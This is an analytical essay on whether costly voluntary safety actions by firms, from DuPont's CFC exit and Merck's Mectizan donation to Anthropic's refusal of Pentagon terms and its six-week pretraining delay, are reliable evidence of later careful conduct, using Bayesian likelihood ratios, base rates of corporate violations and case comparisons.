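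The effect of good deeds also seems to depend on what outsiders already know about a firm's faults. In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan looked at the share prices of large American companies after product recalls. Companies with better social ratings did better, and those that were exceptional at both doing good and avoiding harm suffered almost no damage. But companies that did good without avoiding harm lost an additional 2.51 percent of their value on average, or about $500 million for a typical S&P 500 company, according to HEC Paris. Goodwill may therefore be a poor investment for a company whose faults are public, but a better one for a company that has hidden them.

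*Are Philanthropic Firms Climate‐Friendly? (2026)* covers nine sectors in 44 countries from 2002 to 2021 and finds that companies that gave more to charity had better environmental performance, including on carbon emissions and resource use. This may be because prosperous companies can afford both charity and cleaner equipment. Still, the study is much broader than the one on oil, and its findings make it hard to defend a general rule that charity goes with harm. Both studies could be right, because emissions and accidents are different outcomes.

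### Does this apply to spending on safety?

Most of this research concerns charity, advertising or broad social ratings. Unlike a donation to a museum, replacing a pipeline helps prevent leaks. In the invented example above, repairs cut the chance of a spill by three-quarters. They also made goodwill less valuable to the company, because it expected fewer spills that would require forgiveness.

In separate work, Dylan Minor found evidence for this distinction by dividing companies' social spending into contributions and investments. Harmful events were more common at companies with high contributions and less common at those with high investments. Minor attributes the first result to moral hazard among managers. Companies with high contributions also lost value on average when a harmful event occurred, which suggests that investors do not always accept charity as an excuse.

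The results on charity are therefore no reason to distrust a firm for spending money to reduce the hazard in question. They apply more directly to gifts such as Merck's Mectizan, which did not make Merck's other drugs safer. Even there, a link found among oil companies is weak evidence about a drug company.

Like charity, safety spending can earn a firm goodwill while leaving a different danger in place. DuPont's exit from CFCs improved its reputation but did nothing about the PFOA in two towns' water. A firm may also spend on the hazards that outsiders count. Observers can guard against this by asking which accidents the spending would prevent if nobody ever heard about it. After the Texas City explosion, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries at its American refineries as a sign that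 it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

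## How much should one costly action change our view of a firm?

Outsiders who judge a costly safety action only by its price can be misled, much as BP was by its injury rate. What matters is the likelihood ratio, here the share of careful firms that would take the action divided by the share of careless firms that would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

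odds after the action = odds before the action × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the firm is careful divided by the probability that it is careless.

### Two examples from even odds

Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the odds are 1. The firm then withdraws a dangerous solvent, which costs it $90 million. If 60 percent of careful firms and 40 percent of careless ones would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5, and the probability that the firm is careful rises from 50 percent to 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent.

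Suppose the firm instead lets an outside inspector read all its internal safety files, at a cost of $1 million. If 60 percent of careful firms but only 5 percent of careless ones would agree, the ratio is 12. The probability that the firm is careful rises to 12/13, or about 92 percent.

The withdrawal costs ninety times as much as the inspection but is much weaker evidence. As in Spence's model, a higher cost strengthens the evidence only if it deters careless firms more than careful ones. If the withdrawal cost $180 million, perhaps only 30 percent of careful firms and 20 percent of careless ones would go through with it, so the ratio would still be 1.5.

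The answer also depends on what the observer believed at the start.

| Probability that the firm is careful | After the withdrawal | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |

Refusing to act is also evidence. If the firm turns the inspector away, the likelihood ratio is 40/95, and the probability falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

Several actions are not always stronger evidence than one. Two withdrawals would raise the probability that a firm is careful from 50 to 69 percent if a careless firm decided on each of them separately. But a careless firm that made the first withdrawal to please its regulator would probably make the second for the same reason, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

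Outsiders seldom know these percentages, but they can sometimes put a limit on the ratio. If 90 percent of the firms in an industry take an action and half of all the firms are careful, then at least 80 percent of the careless firms must have taken it. The ratio cannot be higher than 100/80, so the action can raise the probability that a firm is careful from 50 percent to at most 56 percent.

### Why the famous cases mislead

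DuPont, Johnson & Johnson, and Merck are memorable because each made a striking gesture and later had a scandal. Such stories can make gestures look worthless even when they are mildly good signs of better later conduct, as these invented figures show.

| | Later scandal | No scandal | Share with a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firms that made a gesture | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 400 firms that made none | 160 | 240 | 40% |

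The firms that made a gesture did better than the others. But a writer looking for ironic stories would choose from the 30 firms that made a gesture and had a scandal, and readers would never hear about the other 470. The story of Volvo's seat belt patent has the opposite bias, since people tell it partly because Volvo's reputation for safety lasted.

Kluin, Blokland and colleagues (2025) warn in *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* that researchers doing case studies may interpret a company's past in light of the scandal that prompted the study.

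The famous companies are also large and old, which gives them many chances to offend. If every plant has a 1 percent chance of a serious violation each year, a company with one plant will probably go decades without any. An equally careful company with 100 plants has a 63 percent chance of at least one each year. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years. Most of those that examined size found that larger companies were more likely to offend. In one study of American paper, oil and steel companies, those with more facilities had more violations in total but a lower rate.

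### How common are serious violations?

An assessment of a firm should start from the base rate, which is how often similar companies offend, whether or not they have taken a costly safety action. That rate is very high for large drug companies. UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices* describes a study in which 85 percent of the companies had paid penalties over 13 years, totaling more than $33 billion. Most had engaged in illegal activities for four or more years.

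Only four of the 26 companies paid no penalties, according to Pain News Network's *GlaxoSmithKline Most Heavily Fined Drug Company*. GlaxoSmithKline paid the most, at $9.8 billion, Johnson and Johnson the third most, at $2.6 billion, and Merck the fifth most, at $2.1 billion. These totals are only a rough guide to safety because they are not adjusted for company size and the most common offences involved pricing, kickbacks and marketing drugs for unapproved uses.

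The penalties against Johnson and Johnson and Merck are evidence about the value of their gestures only if someone chose the two companies without knowing their later records. In that case, the penalties are roughly what we should expect if gestures don't predict later conduct, because two of the 26 companies drawn at random would both have paid penalties 71 percent of the time. If companies that made a gesture had half the usual risk of a penalty, both would have paid only about 18 percent of the time. The two penalties would then be four times as likely if gestures predict nothing, which would be fairly good evidence against using gestures as a predictor. But if people discuss these companies because they offended, both were certain to have offended whether or not gestures predict anything, and the true ratio is 1.

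The high base rate of penalties also limits how much even a good signal can change the forecast. Suppose that half of large drug companies are careful, and that 75 percent of the careful ones and 95 percent of the careless ones will pay a penalty, which gives the 85 percent average. After a company withdraws the solvent, its forecast chance of paying a penalty falls only from 85 percent to 83 percent. After it admits the inspector, the chance falls to 77 percent. Even an observer who is almost sure that the company is careful should expect it to pay a penalty, because most careful companies do.

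For chemical companies, the base rate of violations depends heavily on what counts as one. Kluin and colleagues studied 567 Dutch sites and companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. Between 2007 and 2021, inspectors found at least one violation at 94 percent of them and more than 40 violations at 11 percent. The data did not include how serious each violation was, so drinking coffee in a room with dangerous chemicals counted the same as neglect that led to a devastating fire.

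The rate of serious cases is harder to calculate. Violation Tracker, a database run by the research group Good Jobs First, lists 15 current owners of chemical businesses with at least one American penalty or settlement above $100 million for product safety, pollution or hazardous waste. DuPont is one of them, along with Dow, Solvay and Bayer, which now owns Monsanto. The list includes only companies that paid, so we can't tell from it what share of the industry they represent.

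Studies that cover all industries differ even more in how many companies they find breaking the law. The criminologist Edwin Sutherland found that 68 of the 70 largest American companies had done so repeatedly over about 45 years. A more recent study of 3,385 large companies counted only certain financial and environmental offences over 18 years, and found them at 15 percent of the companies. A forecast that a company will "have a scandal" means little unless it specifies the offence and the period.

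### How quickly does a signal age?

Several of the studies in Kluin and colleagues' review found that a company's past violations help predict its later ones. Pfizer is an example from the drug industry. In 2009, it paid $2.3 billion to settle charges over its marketing and signed an agreement to improve its conduct. It had already signed three such agreements, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

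One reason for such persistence may be that misconduct is profitable. *Harmful Marketing* cites an estimate that Merck made at least $2 billion from Vioxx after penalties and settlements. Liu, Ross and Ramachandran (2026) note that kickbacks to prescribers persist despite penalties. Inspection practices can also contribute to persistence, because inspectors who find a serious violation return to check the repair and may find others.

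But companies' records change a lot over time. In the Dutch chemical study, the 33 companies with the worst early records improved from about nine violations per inspection to about three. Another 36 began with one of the lowest rates and ended with the highest. *Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* describes the distribution of offences among shipping businesses as "in constant motion" and advises regulators to reassess their targets regularly. If a company's record of violations becomes outdated this quickly, one costly action several decades ago is unlikely to be a reliable guide to its conduct now.

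New leaders may change a firm's conduct. Simpson and Koper (1997), in *The changing of the guard*, followed 43 American manufacturers over 22 years and found that violations of competition law generally became less common after a change in top management. It made no difference whether the new leaders came from inside or outside the company. *Meet the new boss*, a student thesis on large American companies from 2000 to 2024, found no significant fall in reoffending after companies dismissed their chief executives for misconduct. The two studies covered different offences and kinds of departure, so both findings could be right.

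Evidence on workplace safety also suggests that leaders matter. Claims Journal's *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces* (2026) covers more than 500 chief executives of large American companies. It reports that companies whose chief executives had lived through severe natural disasters as children had about 24 percent fewer injuries than comparable companies. The experience may have made the executives more careful, or companies that already cared about safety may have tended to hire them. New owners can also make a difference. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* finds a large, lasting fall in injury rates after investment firms bought publicly traded companies.

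Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, estimate that chief executives account for about 30 percent of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores. The share was larger for responsible acts than for irresponsible ones. A voluntary safety action may therefore be better evidence about the current chief executive than about the company habits that cause harm after that person leaves.

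A signal could fade as a company changes chief executives. Suppose each change has an even chance of leaving the company as it was, and otherwise makes it as likely to be careful as a company picked at random. If half of all companies are careful, the 92 percent probability that the company is careful after the inspection falls to 71 percent after one change, 61 percent after two and 55 percent after three. Nobody has measured how fast the signal actually fades, and the rate surely differs between companies. Johnson and Johnson had at least two changes of chief executive between the Tylenol recall and McNeil's quality failures.

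Headquarters may also know little about what its subsidiaries do. Kluin and colleagues describe an Australian study of 33 corporate groups with 1,908 subsidiaries, in which subsidiaries committed most of the offences. The gap between Burke's headquarters and McNeil may therefore be common.

Forecasts of a firm's conduct are hard to check when the harm acts slowly, because the public may not learn of it for decades, as happened with PFOA and with the PCBs in Anniston. Monsanto polluted Anniston before it pledged to cut its air emissions, so the pledge failed to predict how open the company would be about that harm, rather than the harm itself.

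### The cases compared

The table scores five well-known actions by what they cost, whether the company paid once or repeatedly, and how voluntary the action was. It also compares each company's later conduct on the same hazard with its conduct on a different one, and shows whether outsiders knew of the danger.

| Action | Net cost | Payment | Outside pressure | Same hazard | Another hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
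| DuPont leaves CFCs, 1988 | Probably negative | One exit | Strong | Good: left as promised (public) | Bad: PFOA (hidden) |
| Johnson and Johnson recalls Tylenol, 1982 | Small, perhaps negative | Once | Weak at first, then strong | Good: second poisoning (public) | Bad: McNeil's faulty medicines (hidden at first) |
| Merck donates Mectizan, from 1987 | Small | Repeated | Weak | Good: still donating (public) | Bad: Vioxx (partly hidden) |
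| Volvo shares its belt patent, about 1963 | Uncertain, perhaps substantial | Repeated | Weak | Mostly good: crash safety (public) | Bad but minor: rigged commercial (hidden) |
| Exxon builds its safety system, early 1990s | Uncertain, perhaps negative | Repeated | Strong | Probably good: no second *Valdez* (public) | Bad: climate change (public) |

The cases divide most clearly by whether the later hazard was the same one the company had spent money on. All five companies behaved better on that hazard than on the other one. If each result were a coin toss, this would happen one time in 32, but the pattern is much weaker evidence than those odds suggest because the companies and hazards were not chosen at random. Several of the hazards in the last column were included because they contrast sharply with the costly action.

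Whether the hazard was public or hidden distinguishes between the cases nearly as well. The only exception is Exxon, because climate change was already a public issue. At the other four companies, the hazard that the costly action addressed was public and the other was at least partly hidden, so we cannot use the table to separate the two explanations.

Other episodes suggest that the type of hazard and whether the danger is public both matter. In its seat belt recall, Volvo extended its care over a familiar hazard to a hidden fault. Merck behaved better on a different hazard once the danger was public, when it withdrew Vioxx.

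The other three tests cannot explain why the same company behaved well on one hazard and badly on another, because they describe the original action. They might still explain differences between companies. Volvo acted freely, may have given up substantial royalties, and had the mildest lapse in the table. DuPont probably expected to profit from its exit, and its conduct over PFOA was among the worst. Merck does not fit this pattern, because it also acted freely and paid every year, yet Vioxx did enormous harm. Five companies, with one exception among them, are too few to settle the question.

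Repeated costly actions have a practical advantage over a single one because they keep showing what a company's current leaders are willing to do. A lapse, such as DuPont's in its research on CFC substitutes, is also new evidence.

### The study that would settle it

A proper study would begin with a complete list of large companies in several dangerous industries in, say, 1980, including those that later failed or merged. Researchers would then search for every costly voluntary safety action those companies took in the following decade, and score each for net cost and outside pressure without knowing what the company did later. This would prevent them from deciding in hindsight that a disgraced company's action must have been cheap.

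Researchers would next match each company that took an action with companies that took none but were similar in industry, size, number of plants and past violations. *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* (Miller, 2024) used this kind of matching to compare companies that had paid regulatory penalties with similar ones that had not.

The researchers would follow both groups for at least 30 years and count serious violations per plant, separately for the original hazard and for others. They would also record changes of chief executive and owner, to measure how quickly each signal faded. They could then calculate the likelihood ratio directly. In the invented table of 500 firms above, 23 percent of the firms without a scandal had made a gesture (70 of 310), compared with 16 percent of the firms with a scandal (30 of 190). The ratio is about 1.4, close to that of the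 solvent withdrawal.

The study would need about 360 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between scandal rates of 30 and 40 percent at the usual level of significance. The drug study had only 26 companies in total, so no single industry is likely to have enough companies.

Records of later conduct are also hard to use. Violation Tracker combines data from more than 400 American agencies, according to Good Jobs First's *user guide*. But its 80,000 environmental cases go back only to 2000, according to Good Jobs First's *environmental penalties*, and most of the famous safety actions came earlier. The database also files cases by the date of the penalty. It lists an Alabama settlement over McNeil's phantom recall under 2015, six years after the recall. Researchers would have to find out when the conduct in each case occurred, or they might blame new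 managers for what their predecessors did.

Hidden hazards are the hardest to include in a study of companies' later conduct, because companies that conceal them successfully look clean. Injury rates and pollution measurements would catch some, and lawsuit documents would reveal others, but only at companies that someone had sued. A study finished in 1998 would have recorded no offence by DuPont over PFOA.

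## What do the precedents imply for AI developers' costly gestures?

AI developers have taken costly voluntary safety actions only since about 2019, so there aren't yet 30 years of later conduct to examine. But relevant developments have already followed several of the early gestures.

### Models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing, since it had no products to sell. The delay also gave little protection, because two recent computer science graduates announced in August that they had rebuilt the model.

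The staged release of GPT-2 was a poor guide to OpenAI's later conduct. The company kept GPT-2's successor on its own servers too, but by then it was charging for access, so secrecy also helped it make money. In November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to the public, which set off a race among its rivals. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by 2026 OpenAI was spending less time on safety testing before release.

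The GPT-2 decision was a better guide to how some of the people involved would act than to how OpenAI would. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits the decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, and notes that Dario Amodei led the researchers who built the model. Both men later co-founded Anthropic, which held back an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

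In a 2023 brief, CSET gave Anthropic's delayed release of an early version of Claude as an example of a costly signal. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which Anthropic could not recover. It considered the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, a less effective signal because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

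Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He may be right, but Google also kept a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public until ChatGPT appeared. Google's executives talked about the risk to its reputation, and the company had a search business to protect. Because a firm with those motives also held back its chatbot, doing so in 2022 was only modest evidence of unusual care.

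It was also weak evidence that Anthropic would stay out of the race. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race by September 2026. Amodei answers that a leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top".

Mythos is the clearest case of Anthropic repeating its earlier restraint. The company published a 244-page system card for a model it was not releasing, and gave access to about 40 companies so they could fix security holes before attackers found them. But a company that accepts all the losses of holding back a model can still fail to contain the hazard. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement.

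Critics suspected other motives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists a third theory, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. If so, Anthropic gave up very little by withholding it. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, after signing large computing deals. That timing fits this theory, but it also fits the official account, because defenders had had time to prepare by then.

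Not every restricted release is a gesture. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that OpenAI staggered access to GPT-5.6 in response to a request from the Trump administration.

### Promises and what became of them

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised share.

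OpenAI's support for the team lapsed much as DuPont's research on CFC substitutes had. OpenAI had promised a specific amount but published no schedule or accounts, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left.

Anthropic made a larger promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind them. A revision in early 2026 dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

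Google has also withdrawn a promise. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, it said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Google took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, later dismissed employees who protested, and removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Sundar Pichai led Google in both 2018 and 2025, so a change of leader does not explain the reversal.

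| Promise | Who judged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1975: stop making CFCs if credible research shows a significant threat | DuPont | It demanded stronger proof for 13 years, then announced its exit |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons or surveillance | Google | It removed the promise after seven years |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its existing computing power for alignment | OpenAI | It dissolved the team after ten months |
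| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic | It dropped the commitment after about two and a half years |

DuPont kept the wording of its pledge but raised the standard of evidence it required. Anthropic changed its wording publicly, which was more honest and gave critics a definite change to object to. But Anthropic's customers and neighbours then had less to hold the company to than DuPont's had in 1988, when three senators could still invoke DuPont's old pledge.

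The reasons differed too. DuPont could expect a treaty to bind its competitors, so it would not lose the market to them by leaving CFCs. Anthropic could not expect its rivals to be bound in the same way when it revised its policy. A company that promises to stop alone stands to lose the most just when the promise starts to matter, because that is when rivals gain most from carrying on. Observers should therefore have doubted the 2023 pledge from the beginning, even if they trusted the people who made it.

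Amodei made a new conditional promise in November 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is looser than DuPont's because it depends on a change in Anthropic's own belief, whereas DuPont's referred to credible research, which outsiders could read and argue about.

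### Turning down a customer

In early 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise in writing that it would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract, according to Huxiu's profile *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had set a Friday deadline, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined the day before. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing a *New Yorker* investigation.

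The contract was small, at about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The designation was the more serious threat because it could drive away other customers who worked with the military, and Anthropic knew of that threat when it refused. Its annualised revenue still grew from $9 billion to more than $60 billion by September, so any loss is hard to see, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

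*Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (Drew, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic was preparing to sue. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, noted that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

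The refusal may have done little to reduce the hazard. The official looking for a replacement had contacted Altman at least two days before the deadline and found him "willing to jump". But OpenAI was not yet accredited for classified work, so the Pentagon lost some time.

Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about the company than its decision to hold back a chatbot. A firm interested only in money would probably have accepted the terms, as most military suppliers do. The refusal won praise from people who distrusted the Pentagon, but the company could not have known that this praise would outweigh the harm from a government blacklist.

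Other developers have given up business with less at stake. In 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, and most observers expected Amazon to win. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a federal law governed its use. The market was small and several competitors made similar announcements that week, but Microsoft kept the ban and tightened it in 2024. In 2021, Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. A court approved its $650 million settlement of a privacy lawsuit over the system that same year. By 2024, Meta was testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements.

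Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks describing how they will manage dangerous capabilities. Writing a framework costs little, so it is weaker evidence about a developer than turning down a sale.

### The delay of November 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to Huxiu. A careless company could agree as easily as a careful one, so the endorsements don't show how careful any of these companies is.

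On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data, from November to January, by at least six weeks. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment.

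Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's current products would stay on sale during a six-week delay, but the company would lose the added revenue from its next model. That loss is difficult to estimate. If the model would raise revenue by 10 percent, or $6 billion a year, the delay would cost about $700 million, more than three times the value of the Pentagon contract. The loss would be greater if a competitor overtook Anthropic in the meantime, and smaller if the extra work produced a model that customers trusted more.

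Anthropic is probably giving up something by delaying training and pausing releases, but outsiders cannot tell how much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent its computing power on refining them anyway. If so, Anthropic loses little by delaying training but more by pausing releases, because it would soon have new models that it could not sell. If it has no such models, it loses little for now by pausing releases and more by delaying training.

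The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues.

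The 14-day wait looks less impressive but may do more. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

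These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. Anthropic said it delayed training mainly to improve alignment and to better protect its model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Six weeks of good security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have otherwise. Anthropic thereby implicitly admitted that its security and alignment were below its own standard when training was due to begin. Like DuPont, which had no substitute ready when the evidence turned against CFCs, Anthropic had prepared too slowly, but it delayed training to catch up.

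A less flattering reading comes from Denicolò's model, in which a firm overcomplies to bring about a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Amodei presented the steps as a demonstration of his belief in five principles for legislation, some of which Anthropic already follows. Karpf adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for a slowdown in a race it was leading. An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much of state law. But in the November essay Amodei opposed broad federal override of state law and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, positions that a firm seeking only a comfortable rule would be unlikely to take.

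### Three gestures compared

Anthropic's third recent gesture was to grant outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Nolan (2026) reported the decision in September, and the evaluators had begun work by November. The table applies the five tests used for the industrial cases.

| | Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Admitting outside evaluators | Delaying training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Net cost** | One contract and the risk of a blacklist | Little money, but possible embarrassment | Uncertain, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars |
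| **Payment** | Once, with continuing legal costs | Repeated, as long as access lasts | Once |
| **Outside pressure** | Strong, against the action | Weak at first, then some from the White House | Some, from expected laws and public concern |
| **Hazard addressed** | Misuse by a government | Whatever the evaluators can see | Stolen or misaligned models |
| **Public or hidden** | Public | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden |

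The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle. But it is weak evidence of how the company will handle a dangerous fault in its own model, just as Merck's donation of Mectizan was weak evidence of how it would handle Vioxx.

Admitting evaluators most resembles the invented example of the firm that opened its safety files to an inspector. It is probably weaker evidence, because Anthropic can influence whom it admits and what they may publish. It would be much stronger evidence if the evaluators reported something Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

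Delaying training is the hardest of the three gestures to interpret, since outsiders cannot see when a training run starts. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without taking the action. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would expose a fake delay. The evaluators could also confirm that a delay is real, so the two gestures are worth more together than separately.

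### Sixteen companies and the White House

A broader test is whether developers keep ordinary promises to a government. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the companies kept them.

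The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on every indicator. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores were worst for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero.

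A company that scored zero had published no adequate evidence, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights, and some signatories barely develop models. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. It also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been testing its models before it signed.

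The earliest signatories and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tended to score higher. Early members of Responsible Care, by contrast, polluted more than their size and products would predict. But the early signatories were mostly large AI developers, which publish more about their models than a company like Apple does. If chemical firms had scored themselves on paperwork, the members of Responsible Care might have scored higher too.

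OpenAI's high score also shows how much such scores depend on what they measure. The 30 indicators did not include its promise of computing power for alignment, so falling short on that promise would not have lowered the score directly.

Voluntary schemes have worked better in some other industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry bodies were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. It draws eight lessons from the two industries' documents, incident statistics and case histories, and concludes that such bodies can be useful in AI.

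Both industries had strong regulators as well. Wildeford notes that airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules, and Thomas points out that the nuclear industry set up its own safety body only after regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Unlike that body, the Frontier Model Forum has no regulator behind it that can shut down a careless member. Thomas proposes making membership compulsory and putting the forum under a federal agency, as with the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

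### Where the analogy is weak

Founders still run several of the leading AI developers, whereas professional managers had long since taken over at DuPont and Merck. This makes a recent gesture more informative, because the people who made it will probably make the next few decisions too. But outsiders have never seen most of these companies under a second leader. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has a trust whose members can remove a majority of its directors if safety and profit conflict, but nobody knows how the trust would act under pressure from public shareholders.

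Competition is much faster in AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that holds back under this pressure gives up more, so it deserves more credit than one in a less competitive market. But the same pressure makes promises about the future less reliable, as Anthropic's revised policy shows. Safety measures also become outdated sooner. Volvo could use the same seat belt for decades, while a safeguard designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

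The worst hazards of AI are still forecasts. DuPont acted only after scientists had measured the loss of ozone, so a developer that holds back a model before anyone has been hurt is acting on weaker evidence and shows more caution. But an unmeasured danger is easy to exaggerate for publicity, and outsiders may never learn whether the restraint prevented anything. Some dangers are no longer hypothetical, though. Mythos could find thousands of real security holes, and Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

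Waiting for proof could also be disastrous. Wildeford compares AI with dams, whose occasional failures taught engineers and legislators what to require. A bad enough AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it. A conditional pledge like DuPont's is therefore less useful for AI, since the evidence that would trigger it may arrive too late.

AI developers face few inspectors and control most of the information about their models. Their situation is therefore closer to DuPont's with PFOA than to that of carmakers, and their public gestures are weaker evidence of how they behave in private. However, AI companies leak. Their employees change jobs often, sign public letters and explain on social media why they resigned. An AI developer would find it difficult to hide a problem for as long as DuPont, which kept its knowledge of PFOA in the water from the public for almost two decades.

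Those employees also change the net cost of a gesture. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Huxiu reports that 44 people moved there from OpenAI while nine went the other way. A careless firm would want that advantage too, but it would have trouble keeping staff who had joined because of safety and could see that the firm was neglecting it.

### How much credit?

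The best case for crediting Anthropic is that it has accepted losses in several different ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list Amodei gave in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who criticised the company in October 2026. The list included supporting California's AI safety law, strict filters on biological questions, delaying Mythos, the Pentagon dispute and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A selfish explanation is less convincing when it needs a different motive for each action, even if those motives are easy to find.

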